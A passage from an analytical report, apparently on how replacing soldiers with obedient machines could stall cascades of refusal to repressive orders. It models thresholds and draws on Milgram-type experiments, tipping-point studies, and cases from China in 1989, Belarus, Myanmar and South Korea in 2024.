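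The model assumes that someone will always carry out the authority's punishments. In an army, securing that obedience is a central difficulty, because a commander who orders an arrest depends on soldiers or military police, who may also be watching what others do before deciding whether to obey. If machines could make the arrests, a few of them might matter more in that role than in the firing line.

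### When machines change the thresholds

The arguments about expectations and punishment both suggest that machines would affect the soldiers who remain, not just the posts they fill. Suppose that machines raise every soldier's threshold by d percentage points. A soldier who used to need x others now needs x + d, so the share of the force willing to refuse when x are refusing falls from F(x) to F(x − d). The gap between the curve and the diagonal becomes

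F(x − d) − x = F(y) − y − d, where y = x − d

The slack, which is the narrowest gap, therefore shrinks by exactly d. Replacing a targeted share q of the force shrinks it by q. If both happen at once, the remaining slack is the original slack minus q minus d, and the cascade stalls when this falls below zero. This holds even if the instigators ignore the machines and refuse as before, because everyone else's higher thresholds narrow the gap just as much.

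In the bell-curve force with a slack of 4.1 points, small changes in thresholds have large effects.

| Rise in every threshold | Targeted replacement that stalls the cascade | Random replacement that stalls it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 37% |
| 1 point | 3.1% | 30% |
| 2 points | 2.1% | 22% |
| 3 points | 1.1% | 12% |
| 4 points | 0.1% | 1% |

Raising thresholds by slightly more than 4 points, from an average of 25% to just over 29%, would stall the cascade without any replacement. No survey of soldiers could reliably detect a difference that small. Higher thresholds also make the cascade harder to restart. After targeted replacement of 5%, a one-off shock of about 8% of the force is enough to restart it, but after a 5-point rise in thresholds it takes about 13%.

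Whether machines would raise thresholds in this way depends on why soldiers watch one another. Some soldiers want to know whether refusing will stop the operation. For them, a machine that does the same work as the soldier it replaced has no further effect, because the calculations already count it as a colleague who obeys. But if each machine does the work of two soldiers, every 1% of posts that machines take adds an extra 1% to the force's capacity. One more soldier in a hundred then has to refuse to bring capacity down to any given level, so the threshold of everyone who thinks this way rises by one percentage point.

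If all soldiers other than instigators thought this way, stalling the cascade would require replacing about 2% of posts with targeting, instead of 4.1%, and about 3.8% at random, instead of 37%. The advantage of targeting would shrink from a factor of nine to less than two, and the ruler would hardly need to know who the willing refusers were. Machines half as capable as a soldier would instead lower thresholds by half a point for every 1% of posts they took, and targeted replacement would then need about 8%.

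Tyson and Smith's model supports the general direction of this effect. The regime survives if its structural strength plus the support of its adherents exceeds the share of opponents who rebel. An adherent stays loyal if the regime seems likely enough to survive. Machines that never desert would add a fixed amount of support, so each adherent would think the regime more likely to survive and have more reason to stay. Opponents would have less reason to rebel, which would further reassure the adherents.

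For soldiers who mainly fear arrest, thresholds should rise in proportion to the number of people the authority can punish, not by a fixed number of points. In Jehiel and Leduc's model, each participant's risk is that number divided by the number who have joined. If machines let commanders arrest 10% more people, a soldier who needed 10% of the force to join him now needs 11%, one who needed 50% needs 55%, and an instigator's threshold stays at zero.

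A proportional rise does much less to stop a cascade, because it barely affects the people with the lowest thresholds. Multiplying every threshold by 1/(1 − q) has the same effect on whether the cascade stalls as randomly replacing a share q of the force. Thresholds would have to rise by about 59% to stall the cascade in the bell-curve force. Machines that slightly improve military policing would therefore change little, while machines that doubled the number of possible arrests would be enough to stall the cascade by themselves.

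Machines may also affect what soldiers have to lose. If soldiers believe that the ruler replaces anyone who seems unreliable, they have a reason to appear loyal, and their thresholds rise. But if they expect machines to take their jobs soon anyway, obedience no longer protects their careers or pensions, and their thresholds may fall. Resentment of the machines would also lower them.

The same arithmetic applies when thresholds fall. If machines replace the 3% of the force most willing to refuse, and everyone else's threshold drops by 3 points, the slack is unchanged. Any larger drop makes the force more likely to refuse than it was without machines. So a ruler could remove the most willing refusers and still face mass refusal if the way they were removed offended enough of the others.

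## Experiments: obedience with and without a first refuser

The models do not specify how many people refuse an order when nobody else has, or how many more refuse once somebody does. Psychologists and economists have run experiments relevant to both, though none of those described here involved soldiers or replaced a refuser with a machine.

### Milgram's two confederates

In the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962, an experimenter told each participant to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, and the person receiving them was an actor. In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, Milgram (1965) added two confederates, actors who posed as fellow "teachers". In one version, both confederates refused to go on, while the experimenter urged the participant to continue. In another, they obeyed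 and pressed the participant to do the same.

In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the results against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. They counted participants who went to 450 volts as obedient.

| What the two confederates did | Participants who defied the experimenter |
|---|---|
| Refused | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| No confederates present | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Obeyed | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

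Replacing two refusers with two obedient colleagues cut defiance from 36 participants to 11. This is the closest laboratory counterpart to a ruler replacing the first refusers with machines. Most of the fall came from losing the refusers. Having obedient colleagues rather than none changed the result by only four people, a difference that chance could easily produce. When Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 of Milgram's conditions together, they found that peer pressure to disobey had a strong effect, while peer pressure to obey had a marginal one.

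A threshold model predicts this asymmetry. A participant working alone and one sitting beside two obedient colleagues both see zero refusals, so the same thresholds are met. For the same reason, the results cannot show whether an obedient companion counts as part of the group once somebody else has refused. Testing this would require a condition with one refuser and one obedient peer, which none of Milgram's 23 conditions had.

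If we treat them as thresholds, the counts suggest that nearly three participants in ten would refuse even if everyone around them obeyed, about six in ten would refuse only if others did, and one in ten would obey even beside two refusers. By comparison, only 4.8% of the bell-curve force with a standard deviation of 15% were instigators. If soldiers were like Milgram's participants, a ruler would have to replace more than a quarter of them to remove everyone willing to refuse alone, and a random squad of nine would have only about a 6% chance of containing no such person.

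In another of Milgram's conditions, a confederate gave the shocks while the participant only read out the questions, and three of 40 participants refused. If the same holds for soldiers, machines that did the shooting could reduce refusal among the humans who drive and stand guard for them, whatever the thresholds of the soldiers the machines replaced. In a condition where two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on, 16 of 20 participants stopped, so an open split among officers might increase refusal almost as much as two refusing comrades would. When the person receiving the shocks was a friend or relative, 17 of 20 participants defied the experimenter, which fits Granovetter's view that thresholds depend on the situation.

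### Doubts about the data, and later experiments

Haslam and colleagues note that many of Milgram's participants apparently doubted that the experiment was what it seemed, and that recordings show the experimenter often went beyond the scripted prompts. Either problem could distort the comparison between conditions. A participant who suspects a hoax has little reason to stop, and might take a confederate's refusal as a hint about what the experimenter really wants.

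The groups were also small. When Milgram repeated a condition and changed only the actors, the number who obeyed fell from 26 of 40 to 20 of 40. A gap of four people between two conditions therefore means very little, but a gap of 25 is hard to explain by such variation.

The result for refusing peers has held up less well than the general finding of high obedience. *Obedience to Authority*, from FORRT, a network that promotes open and reproducible research, describes psychologist Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication. In it, 70% of participants continued past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version, a difference that was not statistically significant. But participants who first saw a confederate refuse obeyed as often as those who saw nobody refuse.

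Burger used one refuser where Milgram used two. Perhaps one refusal meets few people's thresholds and a second meets many more. A lone refuser would then have as little effect as the instigator in Granovetter's crowd with nobody at threshold 1. Burger also ended the sessions soon after 150 volts, whereas Milgram's participants had until 450 volts to follow the refusers. Nobody has separated these explanations, and Milgram's 90% looks like a high estimate of the effect early refusers can have.

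Later experiments also found fewer people who refuse alone. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) asked participants to go up to 150 volts, and four of the 40 in the standard role refused. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that 27 of the roughly 800 volunteers one researcher had tested in experiments with real shocks disobeyed, or 3.3%.

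These shares are not directly comparable, because the procedures differed and people in Milgram's full experiment had longer to change their minds. Still, the difference between about 3% and over 30% matters a great deal for targeted replacement. At the low end, a few machines could replace every instigator, and a platoon of 30 would have about a one-in-three chance of containing no instigator in the first place.

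### Strangers who could talk to each other

Milgram's participants had no other genuine participant to talk to. In *Encounters with Unjust Authority* (1982), William Gamson, Bruce Fireman and Steven Rytina let groups of strangers talk to one another. A fictitious research company hired people to discuss, on camera, a dispute between an oil company and a service station manager. During the session, the company's representative told some of them to argue against the manager regardless of their own views. Finally, he asked everyone to sign an affidavit letting the company use the recordings in court. In 16 of the 33 groups, every member refused to sign.

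Groups that began objecting early were more likely to rebel successfully. An early objector could turn private unease into a shared view that the company was acting unjustly. But the researchers did not place objectors in groups at random, so a group with an early objector may simply have had many members who were ready to object.

Gamson and his co-authors also considered whether a group needs a minimum of know-how, such as experience of organising, before it can rebel. If it does, replacing a former union organiser with a machine could deprive a platoon of needed know-how as well as a low threshold.

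### Tipping points in the laboratory

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested a threshold model on 1,020 students in 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, the computer paired students at random and each chose blue or green. At first everybody earned more from blue. Then, one after another, the students began to earn more from green, until the whole group would have gained by switching. A student whose partner chose the other colour paid a penalty that grew with the number of people choosing that colour, so the first to switch paid the most.

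In the model, a student's threshold for switching is

0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p

where b is the gain from choosing the preferred colour, p is the largest possible penalty, and γ is the number of rounds by which the student expects their own switch to speed up the group's change. A student with a threshold below zero is willing to go first. The group's tipping point is the share of switchers at which even students with γ = 0 gain by switching, which is 0.5 − 0.5b/p.

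The model predicted that groups would change colour if their tipping point was below about 35%. Eleven of the 12 groups with a tipping point of 23% or 30% did so, and none of the six with a tipping point of 43% did. Six more groups set their own penalties high, which put their average tipping point at 40%, and only one of them changed. The model correctly predicted the outcome for 23 of these 24 groups. It also performed well when the researchers estimated γ from half of the conditions and used that estimate to predict the others.

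The formula also gives the share of instigators. Andreoni and colleagues estimated that γ averaged 1.73, with a standard deviation of 1.91. By this report's calculation, those figures imply that about 1% of students who preferred green would have gone first when the tipping point was 43%, and about 55% when it was 30%. A ruler who raised the penalty for refusal or reduced its benefits could therefore deter most instigators without replacing anybody or knowing who they were.

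Further groups, all with a tipping point of 43%, tested ways of encouraging change.

| What the researchers added | Groups that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 6 |
| Immediate information about others' choices | 1 of 6 |
| A reward for early switchers if their colour won | 3 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 3 of 6 |
| Public information about what most people now preferred | 4 of 6 |
| A poll of everyone's preferences | 5 of 6 |

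The reward produced early switchers in all six groups, but half the groups still failed to change. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that the reward did nothing for people with slightly higher thresholds, who also had to switch for the group to change. The same thing happens in a force whose narrowest gap lies above the instigators. Immediate information reduced attempts to start a change, apparently because students quickly saw that most others were still choosing blue. A soldier who can see a whole parade ground obeying might be discouraged in the same way.

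The poll worked best, although it paid nobody to go first. This supports the idea that shared expectations can partly replace instigators. A ruler who had replaced the people most willing to refuse might still have reason to fear an anonymous survey of the rest.

Students who switched early tended to be more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform. Men and women did not differ. Most early switchers would have earned more if everybody had stayed with blue, even in groups that did change. A ruler could use risk tolerance and unwillingness to conform as a rough guide to which soldiers to replace.

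No group in this experiment had its instigators replaced by players who always chose blue. Damon Centola and colleagues had done roughly the reverse in 2018, planting people who stuck to a new convention whatever the others did. Andreoni and colleagues report that their own model correctly predicts which of Centola's groups tipped.

### Starting with the willing or the resistant

Experiments provide much less evidence on which people a campaign should persuade first. The case against starting with the most willing rests on proofs and simulations by Efferson and colleagues, though they also had field evidence that resistant people are harder to persuade. In an experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, the people most in favour of female genital cutting were the least likely to respond.

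Campaigns against cutting have traditionally worked with people and communities already inclined to give it up. Efferson and colleagues cite recent research that found little sign of the change spreading to others. Their theory predicts this, but the same thing would happen if families hardly influenced one another, so the finding is weak evidence about whom to target.

Their work also suggests that people's response to an appeal depends on who makes it. In 1956 a council of local leaders in Kenya's Meru district banned female genital cutting. Many people saw the council members as tools of the colonial authorities, and thousands defied the ban, partly to assert their own identity. Similarly, a call to refuse orders could strengthen obedience if soldiers thought it came from a foreign enemy.

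### When others' participation discourages people

Threshold models assume that people become more willing to act as more others do. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in Hong Kong.

A week before the city's annual democracy march on 1 July 2016, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go and what share of the other survey participants they thought planned to go. The true figure was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers told this figure to a random two-thirds of the students. Compared with similar students who were not told, those who had guessed too low raised their forecast of actual student turnout by about 4.5 percentage points, and those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5 points.

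Two weeks after the march, 1,234 students said whether they had gone. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Student's original guess | Marched, not told the figure | Marched, told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more people planned to, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. The evidence for the second effect is stronger, since the first was significant only at the 10% level. Both effects rest on the choices of just 37 marchers, and the second would look much weaker if four or five students in the group with one marcher had gone.

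Cantoni and colleagues had to rely on students' own reports, but a separate test suggested that students answered questions about nonviolent opposition honestly. A wish to please the researchers does not explain the pattern either, because students who took a high figure as encouragement would have become more likely to march.

The reversal has several possible reasons. Some students may have left the effort to others once they expected a good turnout. Students also thought a larger march was more likely both to succeed and to provoke a violent crackdown. And a small march gives committed people a better chance to show how committed they are.

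If soldiers behaved like these students, refusals would not cascade, and replacing some refusers would make other soldiers more willing to refuse. The students' turnout changed by an average of 2.7 points in the opposite direction to a 5.9-point change in expected turnout, or about 0.46 points for each point. If that ratio held at every level, replacing refusers who made up 10% of a force with machines would reduce refusal by 10/1.46, or about 7 points, because other soldiers would partly fill the gap.

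However, a soldier in a firing line who leaves refusal to others has to fire, or at least appear to, whereas a student who leaves the march to others can stay at home. Soldiers far from the crowd seem more likely to rely on others, because they can keep their records clean while hoping that the operation fails.

Cantoni and colleagues think the reversal is most likely in long-running movements and under partly democratic governments. In a one-off confrontation that ends with either the dictator or the movement defeated, people may instead follow one another. An army ordered to fire during an uprising faces something like a one-off confrontation. Riot police sent out against the same demonstrators every weekend may be closer to the case of a long-running movement.

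Other studies have mixed results. Cantoni and colleagues cite research in which online networks in Russia, classmates in Chile and mobile phones in Africa increased participation in protests. But people also learned from these sources where to go and why, so the studies cannot isolate the effect of expecting a larger crowd. In 2022, Anselm Hager and colleagues reported that in Germany, supporters of a right-leaning movement became less willing to attend their own protest when they expected it to be larger, while supporters of a left-leaning movement became more willing.

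A later Hong Kong experiment, *Persistent Political Engagement*, gave some students an indirect financial incentive to attend the 2017 march and varied how many of their classmates received the same incentive. Attending made students more likely to join later protests only if enough of their classmates had also received the incentive. Peers could therefore encourage participation in the long run, even at the same university where news of a high turnout had discouraged it in the short run.

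### Volunteers and soldiers

Nobody in these experiments was armed, had sworn to obey or faced a court martial. Most of Milgram's participants faced only an awkward scene if they walked out, and Andreoni's early switchers lost small amounts of money. Military punishment should make instigators, the people who refuse alone, rarer than they were in the laboratory. But an order to kill unarmed people is far worse than an order to press a switch, so more people should be willing to refuse it alone. The experiments therefore do not show whether instigators would be more or less common in an army than in a laboratory.

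Training and loyalty to comrades could also change how soldiers respond to a first refusal. Milgram's participants had just met their fellow teachers and would probably never see them again. Soldiers who have served together for years might join a trusted sergeant in refusing more readily than they would join a stranger, or might feel that by refusing they would abandon their squad.

Milgram's obedient confederates are also an imperfect stand-in for machines. Participants believed the confederates were ordinary people who could have refused but chose not to, which suggested that continuing was acceptable. A machine that cannot refuse gives a soldier no such evidence about what a reasonable person would do. In that respect, a soldier beside a machine may be more like a participant working alone.

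## Cases and surveys: soldiers who refused first

Cases from real armies are harder to interpret than Milgram's experiments, where the experimenter could decide who sat beside a refuser. In an army, rulers and the refusers themselves decide who stays, often based on what they expect everyone else to do. In China in 1989, the leadership removed a general who was unwilling to take part in a crackdown. In Belarus from 2020 and Myanmar from 2021, unwilling police and soldiers left on their own initiative. In South Korea in 2024, those who were unwilling were still at their posts when the order came.

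### China, 1989: a general loses his command

On the afternoon of 18 May 1989, the Beijing Military Region summoned Major General Xu Qinxian from a hospital, where he was recovering from a kidney stone. His superiors told him to send his 38th Group Army into the capital to enforce martial law against the student protests. A six-hour recording of Xu's 1990 court-martial appeared online in November 2025. Two historians of the protests saw no reason to doubt it was authentic, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025).

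In the transcript, published in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu recalls that his army had to provide 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles by 20 May. He told his superiors that the protests needed a political solution, that good and bad people were mixed in the crowds, and that he did not want to take part. Under pressure, he telephoned the order to the army's political commissar, Wang Fuyi, but said he would not command the operation himself.

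Torigian (2026) writes in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* that Yang Shangkun, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, decided that same night to strip Xu of his command. The 38th Army set out without him, and Beijing residents blocked its way on 20 May. On the night of 3 June, it advanced into the city under a new commander, shooting bystanders as well as people who resisted.

This looks like the squad of five with an obedient replacement in Adams's post. The leadership acted as though it feared a cascade, although its fear doesn't show that one would have happened. Senior leaders cut off Xu's contact with his officers. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) describes army documents according to which soldiers heard rumours that the 38th's officers had resigned en masse. To counter the rumours, the army assembled those officers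 to condemn Xu and pledge obedience. A former party researcher also told Jacobs and Buckley that the leadership disconnected many of the telephones senior officials used to talk to one another.

Xu may not have been an instigator. On 19 May his fellow officers persuaded him to lead the army after all, and he began giving instructions for the deployment, unaware that he had already lost his command. Prosecutors said that he never told the military region's leaders he would carry out the order, but both accounts could be true, since he told his own officers. An instigator has a threshold of zero, so a lack of followers gives him no reason to give up. Xu's change of mind fits a low threshold above zero, or one of the random departures from a higher threshold that Macy and Evtushenko simulated. Torigian notes that he was in great pain and that the order stunned him. The leadership may therefore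 have removed a man who would have obeyed.

Several other explanations for the army's obedience do not require a cascade. Xu told the court that the unit would and should carry out the order regardless of who led it. *The Losses in Tiananmen Square* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1989) argued that most officers obeyed once they received unambiguous orders, because they preferred a united army enforcing a bad policy to a divided one. The declassified American cables in the National Security Archive's *Tiananmen at 25 Years* (2014) include a source's remark that "reluctance does not mean disobedience".

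Xu's refusal may even have made his old army more obedient. In Radio Free Asia's *Former PLA Military Driver Recalls 38th Army Commander's Massacre Rebellion*, the driver says that the 38th's officers worried about repercussions for themselves, and that the new leadership carried out the crackdown with "particular resolve". If he is right, the remaining officers felt they had to prove their loyalty, and their thresholds for refusing rose.

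Some others did refuse. Seven retired generals wrote a letter calling for a peaceful solution, although they no longer had troops to withhold. Xu Feng, who commanded the 116th Division of the 39th Group Army, kept his troops in the eastern suburbs on the night of the massacre and pretended that the radio had broken. The 28th Army stopped at Muxidi, west of the square, on 4 June, and its troops abandoned their vehicles instead of attacking the crowd. Both units held back after the killing had begun, so the bloodshed is a more likely cause than Xu Qinxian's example two weeks earlier. Xu Feng's refusal set no example for others, because colleagues who could not reach him could not tell whether he was refusing or his radio had failed.

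The leadership also protected itself without needing to know anyone's threshold. Jacobs and Buckley report that Xu's refusal helped prompt the leadership to mobilise between 180,000 and 250,000 troops from across the country. With that many troops, the operation could succeed even if several units held back.

### Belarus and Myanmar: leaving one by one

After Belarus's disputed presidential election of 9 August 2020, police used violence against protesters in much of the country. Yemelyanov, an officer in Novopolotsk, told DW that the events of 9 and 10 August made him resign, and that five colleagues resigned after he did. This could be a small cascade, or the six could have reached the same decision independently after seeing the same violence.

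The scale of such departures is uncertain. Charter 97's *More Than Two Thousand Employees Dismissed From Ministry Of Internal Affairs* (2021) cites an alleged internal document obtained by BYPOL, an organisation of former officers in exile. The document lists 2,091 dismissals from the Interior Ministry in the first nine months of 2020. Of these, 1,074 came between July and September, roughly double the average of about 510 for each of the two earlier quarters. According to Interfax's *Belarusian police dismiss claims that 1,000 staff members resigned*, the ministry's spokeswoman called reports of a thousand resignations fake and said that over 400 fewer staff were dismissed in 2020 than in 2019. The two sets of figures do not necessarily conflict, because dismissals could have risen in the summer and still been lower over the year than in 2019.

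In Myanmar, where the army seized power on 1 February 2021, the numbers were larger. The International Republican Institute's *Dismantling the Junta from Within* reports that 3,236 soldiers and 9,091 police officers had defected by February 2023, citing figures from the National Unity Government, the shadow government opposing the junta. DIIS's *Defecting soldiers are a significant symbolic blow to Myanmar's military rule* puts the army's strength at 300,000 to 350,000, so the soldiers who defected made up about 1% of it.

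Frontier Myanmar cites a much higher count from the group People's Embrace of roughly 10,000 military defections up to October 2022, about 8,000 of them in 2021. On those figures, the rate fell from about 700 a month in 2021 to about 200 a month in 2022. The defectors left individually, though many conflict analysts consider the defection of whole units necessary for an army to collapse.

If the soldiers most willing to refuse are also the first to leave voluntarily, the force could lose the low end of its threshold distribution without the ruler having to identify anyone. In the bell-curve force with an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 15%, a cascade stalls once the most willing 4.2% have left, if their posts stay empty. If recruits with the same mix of thresholds as the original force fill those posts, the figure rises only to about 4.4%. These are new calculations,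 like the earlier ones. Recruits make little difference because only about 8% of them have thresholds low enough to help keep the cascade going at the point where it is most likely to stall.

The loss of 1% of an army would therefore stop only a cascade that was already close to failing. It might not stop even that one, since a resignation is a refusal colleagues can see. If the police in Novopolotsk still thought of Yemelyanov and the other five as colleagues who had refused, their departure did not weaken a later cascade. Their absence would matter more once new officers who had never known them filled the station.

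The people who left may also have been in the wrong units to affect the repression. Yemelyanov said the police in his city made arrests without violence and that only forces from elsewhere used it. In Myanmar, apparently no one defected from the police force's paramilitary battalions, according to Asialink's *Could defections threaten the survival of Myanmar's military regime?*.

If the forces that remained were more obedient, truncation is only one possible reason. Galeotti argues in *Security forces are Lukashenko's strong right arm and Achilles heel* that many officers in Belarus stayed because they knew they had already gone too far, even though the opposition offered money to those who resigned. OSW's *Focused on survival* (2023) points to high pay and immunity from prosecution. A study for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation found that the government renewed the top leadership of the Interior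 Ministry and two other agencies after August 2020, and that careers there depended mainly on informal networks and loyalty. Money also influenced some of those who left. Asialink reports that some defectors in Myanmar had received financial inducements.

The forces that remained after the early departures were not loyal in all circumstances either. In 2023 OSW still considered the police the weakest link in the Belarusian system, with numerous officers reportedly leaving for civilian jobs. New Mandala's *Defection and revolution in Myanmar* reports that more than 6,000 soldiers surrendered in a later six-month period, some as entire battalions. This resembles a force that has lost its instigators but still collapses after a large enough shock. However, a battalion facing defeat has good reason to surrender whatever other battalions do, and surrendering to an armed enemy is different from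 refusing to shoot protesters.

### South Korea, 2024: reluctant soldiers still at their posts

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. Parliament voted 190 to 0 to end it, and martial law was over by 04:30, according to *2024 South Korean martial law crisis*. Lee Jin-woo, who led the Capital Defense Command, later testified that Yoon had told him to send in four soldiers to bring out each lawmaker, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon gave specific orders for martial law arrests, says army commander* (2024).

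*Who do the soldiers stand for?*, a column in the Asia News Network, argues that field commanders delayed the operation at several points. The helicopters carrying special forces could have arrived 40 minutes earlier, soldiers of the Capital Defense Command did not cross the bridge to the National Assembly, and the special forces who reached it were slow to obey the order to drag out lawmakers. But the generals tried to carry out most of Yoon's orders. The Korea Times (2024) reports that troops sent to take servers from the National Election Commission passed the time eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store and left without the servers.

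Soldiers in several places refused or delayed, but they do not seem to have prompted one another to do so. They were spread across the capital region and had only a few hours, so the soldiers at the bridge are unlikely to have copied the ones eating noodles. They may all have had low thresholds, or they may have responded to the same public news that the president was using the army against parliament.

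The plan depended on several units acting quickly, so the refusals did not need to spread to stop it. Suppose an operation has three essential steps, each with a 70% chance of prompt obedience. All three succeed only about 34% of the time, even if nobody influences anyone else. A ruler facing this problem would gain most from putting machines in the posts the operation depends on, and would not need to know anyone's threshold.

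Reluctant troops were only part of the reason martial law failed. *Testing Democratic Resilience* describes soldiers and police carrying out illegal orders half-heartedly, but also credits the citizens who gathered at the National Assembly and the lawmakers who got inside and voted. The vote also gave the soldiers a lawful reason to withdraw. The troops at the election commission had to stall only until the vote, which is much easier than refusing indefinitely.

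Accounts of that night also come from people with something at stake. Prosecutors later charged those involved with insurrection, so soldiers and officers had good reason to emphasise how slowly they had obeyed. At his trial, Xu Qinxian instead had reason to minimise his disobedience. He denied refusing the order outright, and Torigian suspects he may have played down some of what he had said.

Two developments since then should lower South Korean soldiers' thresholds for refusing next time, because they make refusing safer compared with obeying. A court sentenced Yoon to life in prison on 19 February 2026, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Hwang (2026) reports in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* that in June the defence ministry was reviewing rules that would let soldiers question orders of doubtful legality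 and in some cases refuse them.

### Why the cases cannot prove the model

Nobody measured thresholds in any of these countries. Anyone can choose thresholds afterwards to fit what happened, for example by giving the 38th Army's other officers thresholds of two or more. But those officers' obedience would look the same if they had ignored one another.

Such a case can tell us little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that soldiers influence one another and that they do not. Suppose also that after an army loses a reluctant general, the rest of it obeys in 90% of cases if soldiers influence one another and in 80% if they do not. Seeing the army obey then raises the observer's confidence that soldiers influence one another only from 50% to 53%. The percentages are invented, but both theories predict that most armies will usually obey.

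The records also leave out the most relevant cases, because a ruler who replaces potential refusers before giving an order will usually leave no trial to record. Xu passed his kidney stone on the evening before the meeting. If it had taken two more days, another officer would probably have received the order, and nobody would know that the 38th Army had a reluctant commander. Even though Xu was court-martialed, the recording of his trial took 35 years to become public.

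Better evidence would come from similar units that received the same order, some of which happened to lack their most reluctant members because of illness or leave. Researchers would also need to know who refused when and who could see whom. South Korea's trials may produce some of this information, but the soldiers there seem to have acted too separately for researchers to learn much about cascades from it.

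### What soldiers say they would do

In surveys, soldiers answer questions about refusal before they face the order. From 13 to 30 June 2025, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty US service members. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80% understood their duty to uphold the constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them. Only 9% said they would obey any order, according to The College Fix's *UMass scholars ponder legality of Trump military orders*.

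The survey also asked respondents which actions would be so obviously unlawful that they would have to disobey, as OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025) paraphrases the question. Just over 40% gave specific examples. The most common was harming civilians, which 26% named without prompting, according to Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025). Another 15% gave other examples, such as torturing prisoners. Many others might have agreed with the example of harming civilians if the survey had suggested it, so the 26% is not an estimate of how many would refuse to harm civilians.

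If 80% of soldiers would refuse by themselves, replacing 5% of them could not prevent mass refusal. But soldiers who know they have a duty to refuse may not act on it. In Milgram's experiment, only just over a third of participants defied the experimenter when no confederates were present, and they did not risk a court martial. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls whether troops would actually disobey "a murkier question" in a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

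The published questions also do not measure thresholds, because they don't specify what other soldiers are doing. A respondent who says "I would disobey" might be imagining disobeying alone or with the whole platoon. Researchers could learn more by describing a particular order and asking, "If your platoon had 30 members, how many would have to refuse before you did?" The answers would give a rough threshold distribution for that order.

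Even honest answers would be too imprecise to show whether a cascade would narrowly succeed or narrowly fail. With a random sample of 818, the margin of error on a figure of 80% is nearly three percentage points either way. The slack in the bell-curve force is only 4.1 points, and a small error in soldiers' predictions of their own behaviour could easily exceed that.

### Hidden preferences

Soldiers under a repressive ruler have good reason not to answer survey questions honestly. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of social or political pressure. In Kuran's account, people weigh the penalty for open opposition against the discomfort of hiding their views. The penalty usually falls as the opposition grows, so each person has a threshold for speaking out, which depends on private feelings that others cannot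 observe.

Kuran used this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everybody, including many who took part. People who hated the regime had been helping to make it look popular, and few of them knew how many others were doing the same. An army could look loyal for the same reason, which would make it hard for commanders to find the instigators and for potential refusers to find one another.

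Xu Qinxian would have been hard to identify in advance. While underage, he wrote a letter in blood begging to join the army during the Korean War, according to a historian who interviewed him. He served for nearly forty years and rose to command one of the country's best units. A general at the meeting on 18 May told investigators that nobody had expected such words from him. A loyalty test based on his record would probably have ranked him among the last people to replace.

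The Belarusian police may have had slightly more warning about an officer named Kolos, who recorded a video and fled to Poland. His station said it had extended his contract by one year instead of the usual five because he was a "mediocre worker", according to BusinessLIVE's *Some police defecting from Belarus where Alexander Lukashenko demands loyalty* (2020). That assessment might have been a sign that he would not cooperate, or his superiors might have been trying to discredit him after he left.

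Testing people for loyalty also gives them more reason to fake it. OSW reports that Belarusian officials must undergo an assessment of their "law-abiding status" to determine whether they are fit to keep serving. An officer with doubts who needs the salary will try to pass. The test may therefore remove officers who complain openly and leave those who have learned to hide their doubts.

### Replacing the wrong soldiers

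A ruler who cannot observe thresholds has to rank soldiers by an imperfect score, based on sources such as service records and informers' reports. The table shows how many posts machines would need to take from the lowest-scoring soldiers in the bell-curve force with a standard deviation of 15%. A correlation of 1 means the score ranks everyone correctly, and 0 means it is no better than random selection. The calculation assumes that scores also follow a bell curve and that soldiers count machines as colleagues who obey.

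| Correlation between score and threshold | Share of the variation in thresholds that the score explains | Posts machines must take to stall the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4.1% |
| 0.8 | 64% | About 6% |
| 0.5 | 25% | About 14% |
| 0.3 | 9% | About 21% |
| 0 | 0% | 37% |

Even a mediocre score is therefore useful to the ruler. With a correlation of 0.5, about five in six machines would replace people who were not instigators, and about half the instigators would keep their posts. The cascade would still stall, with about 8% of the force refusing, but the ruler would need more than three times as many machines as with perfect information.

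Nobody knows what correlation a real security service could achieve. Dozier's threshold estimates for Korean villagers beat ordinary methods of prediction only at a correlation above about 0.7. A ruler whose score reached that correlation would need machines in about 8% of posts. But Dozier's subjects were not trying to hide their thresholds from someone who might punish them.

If the soldiers most ready to refuse are also the most careful to appear loyal, they will have some of the highest loyalty scores, and the ruler will replace soldiers who are less ready to refuse instead. Scores and thresholds would then be negatively correlated, and the ruler would need more machines than if he chose the posts by lottery.

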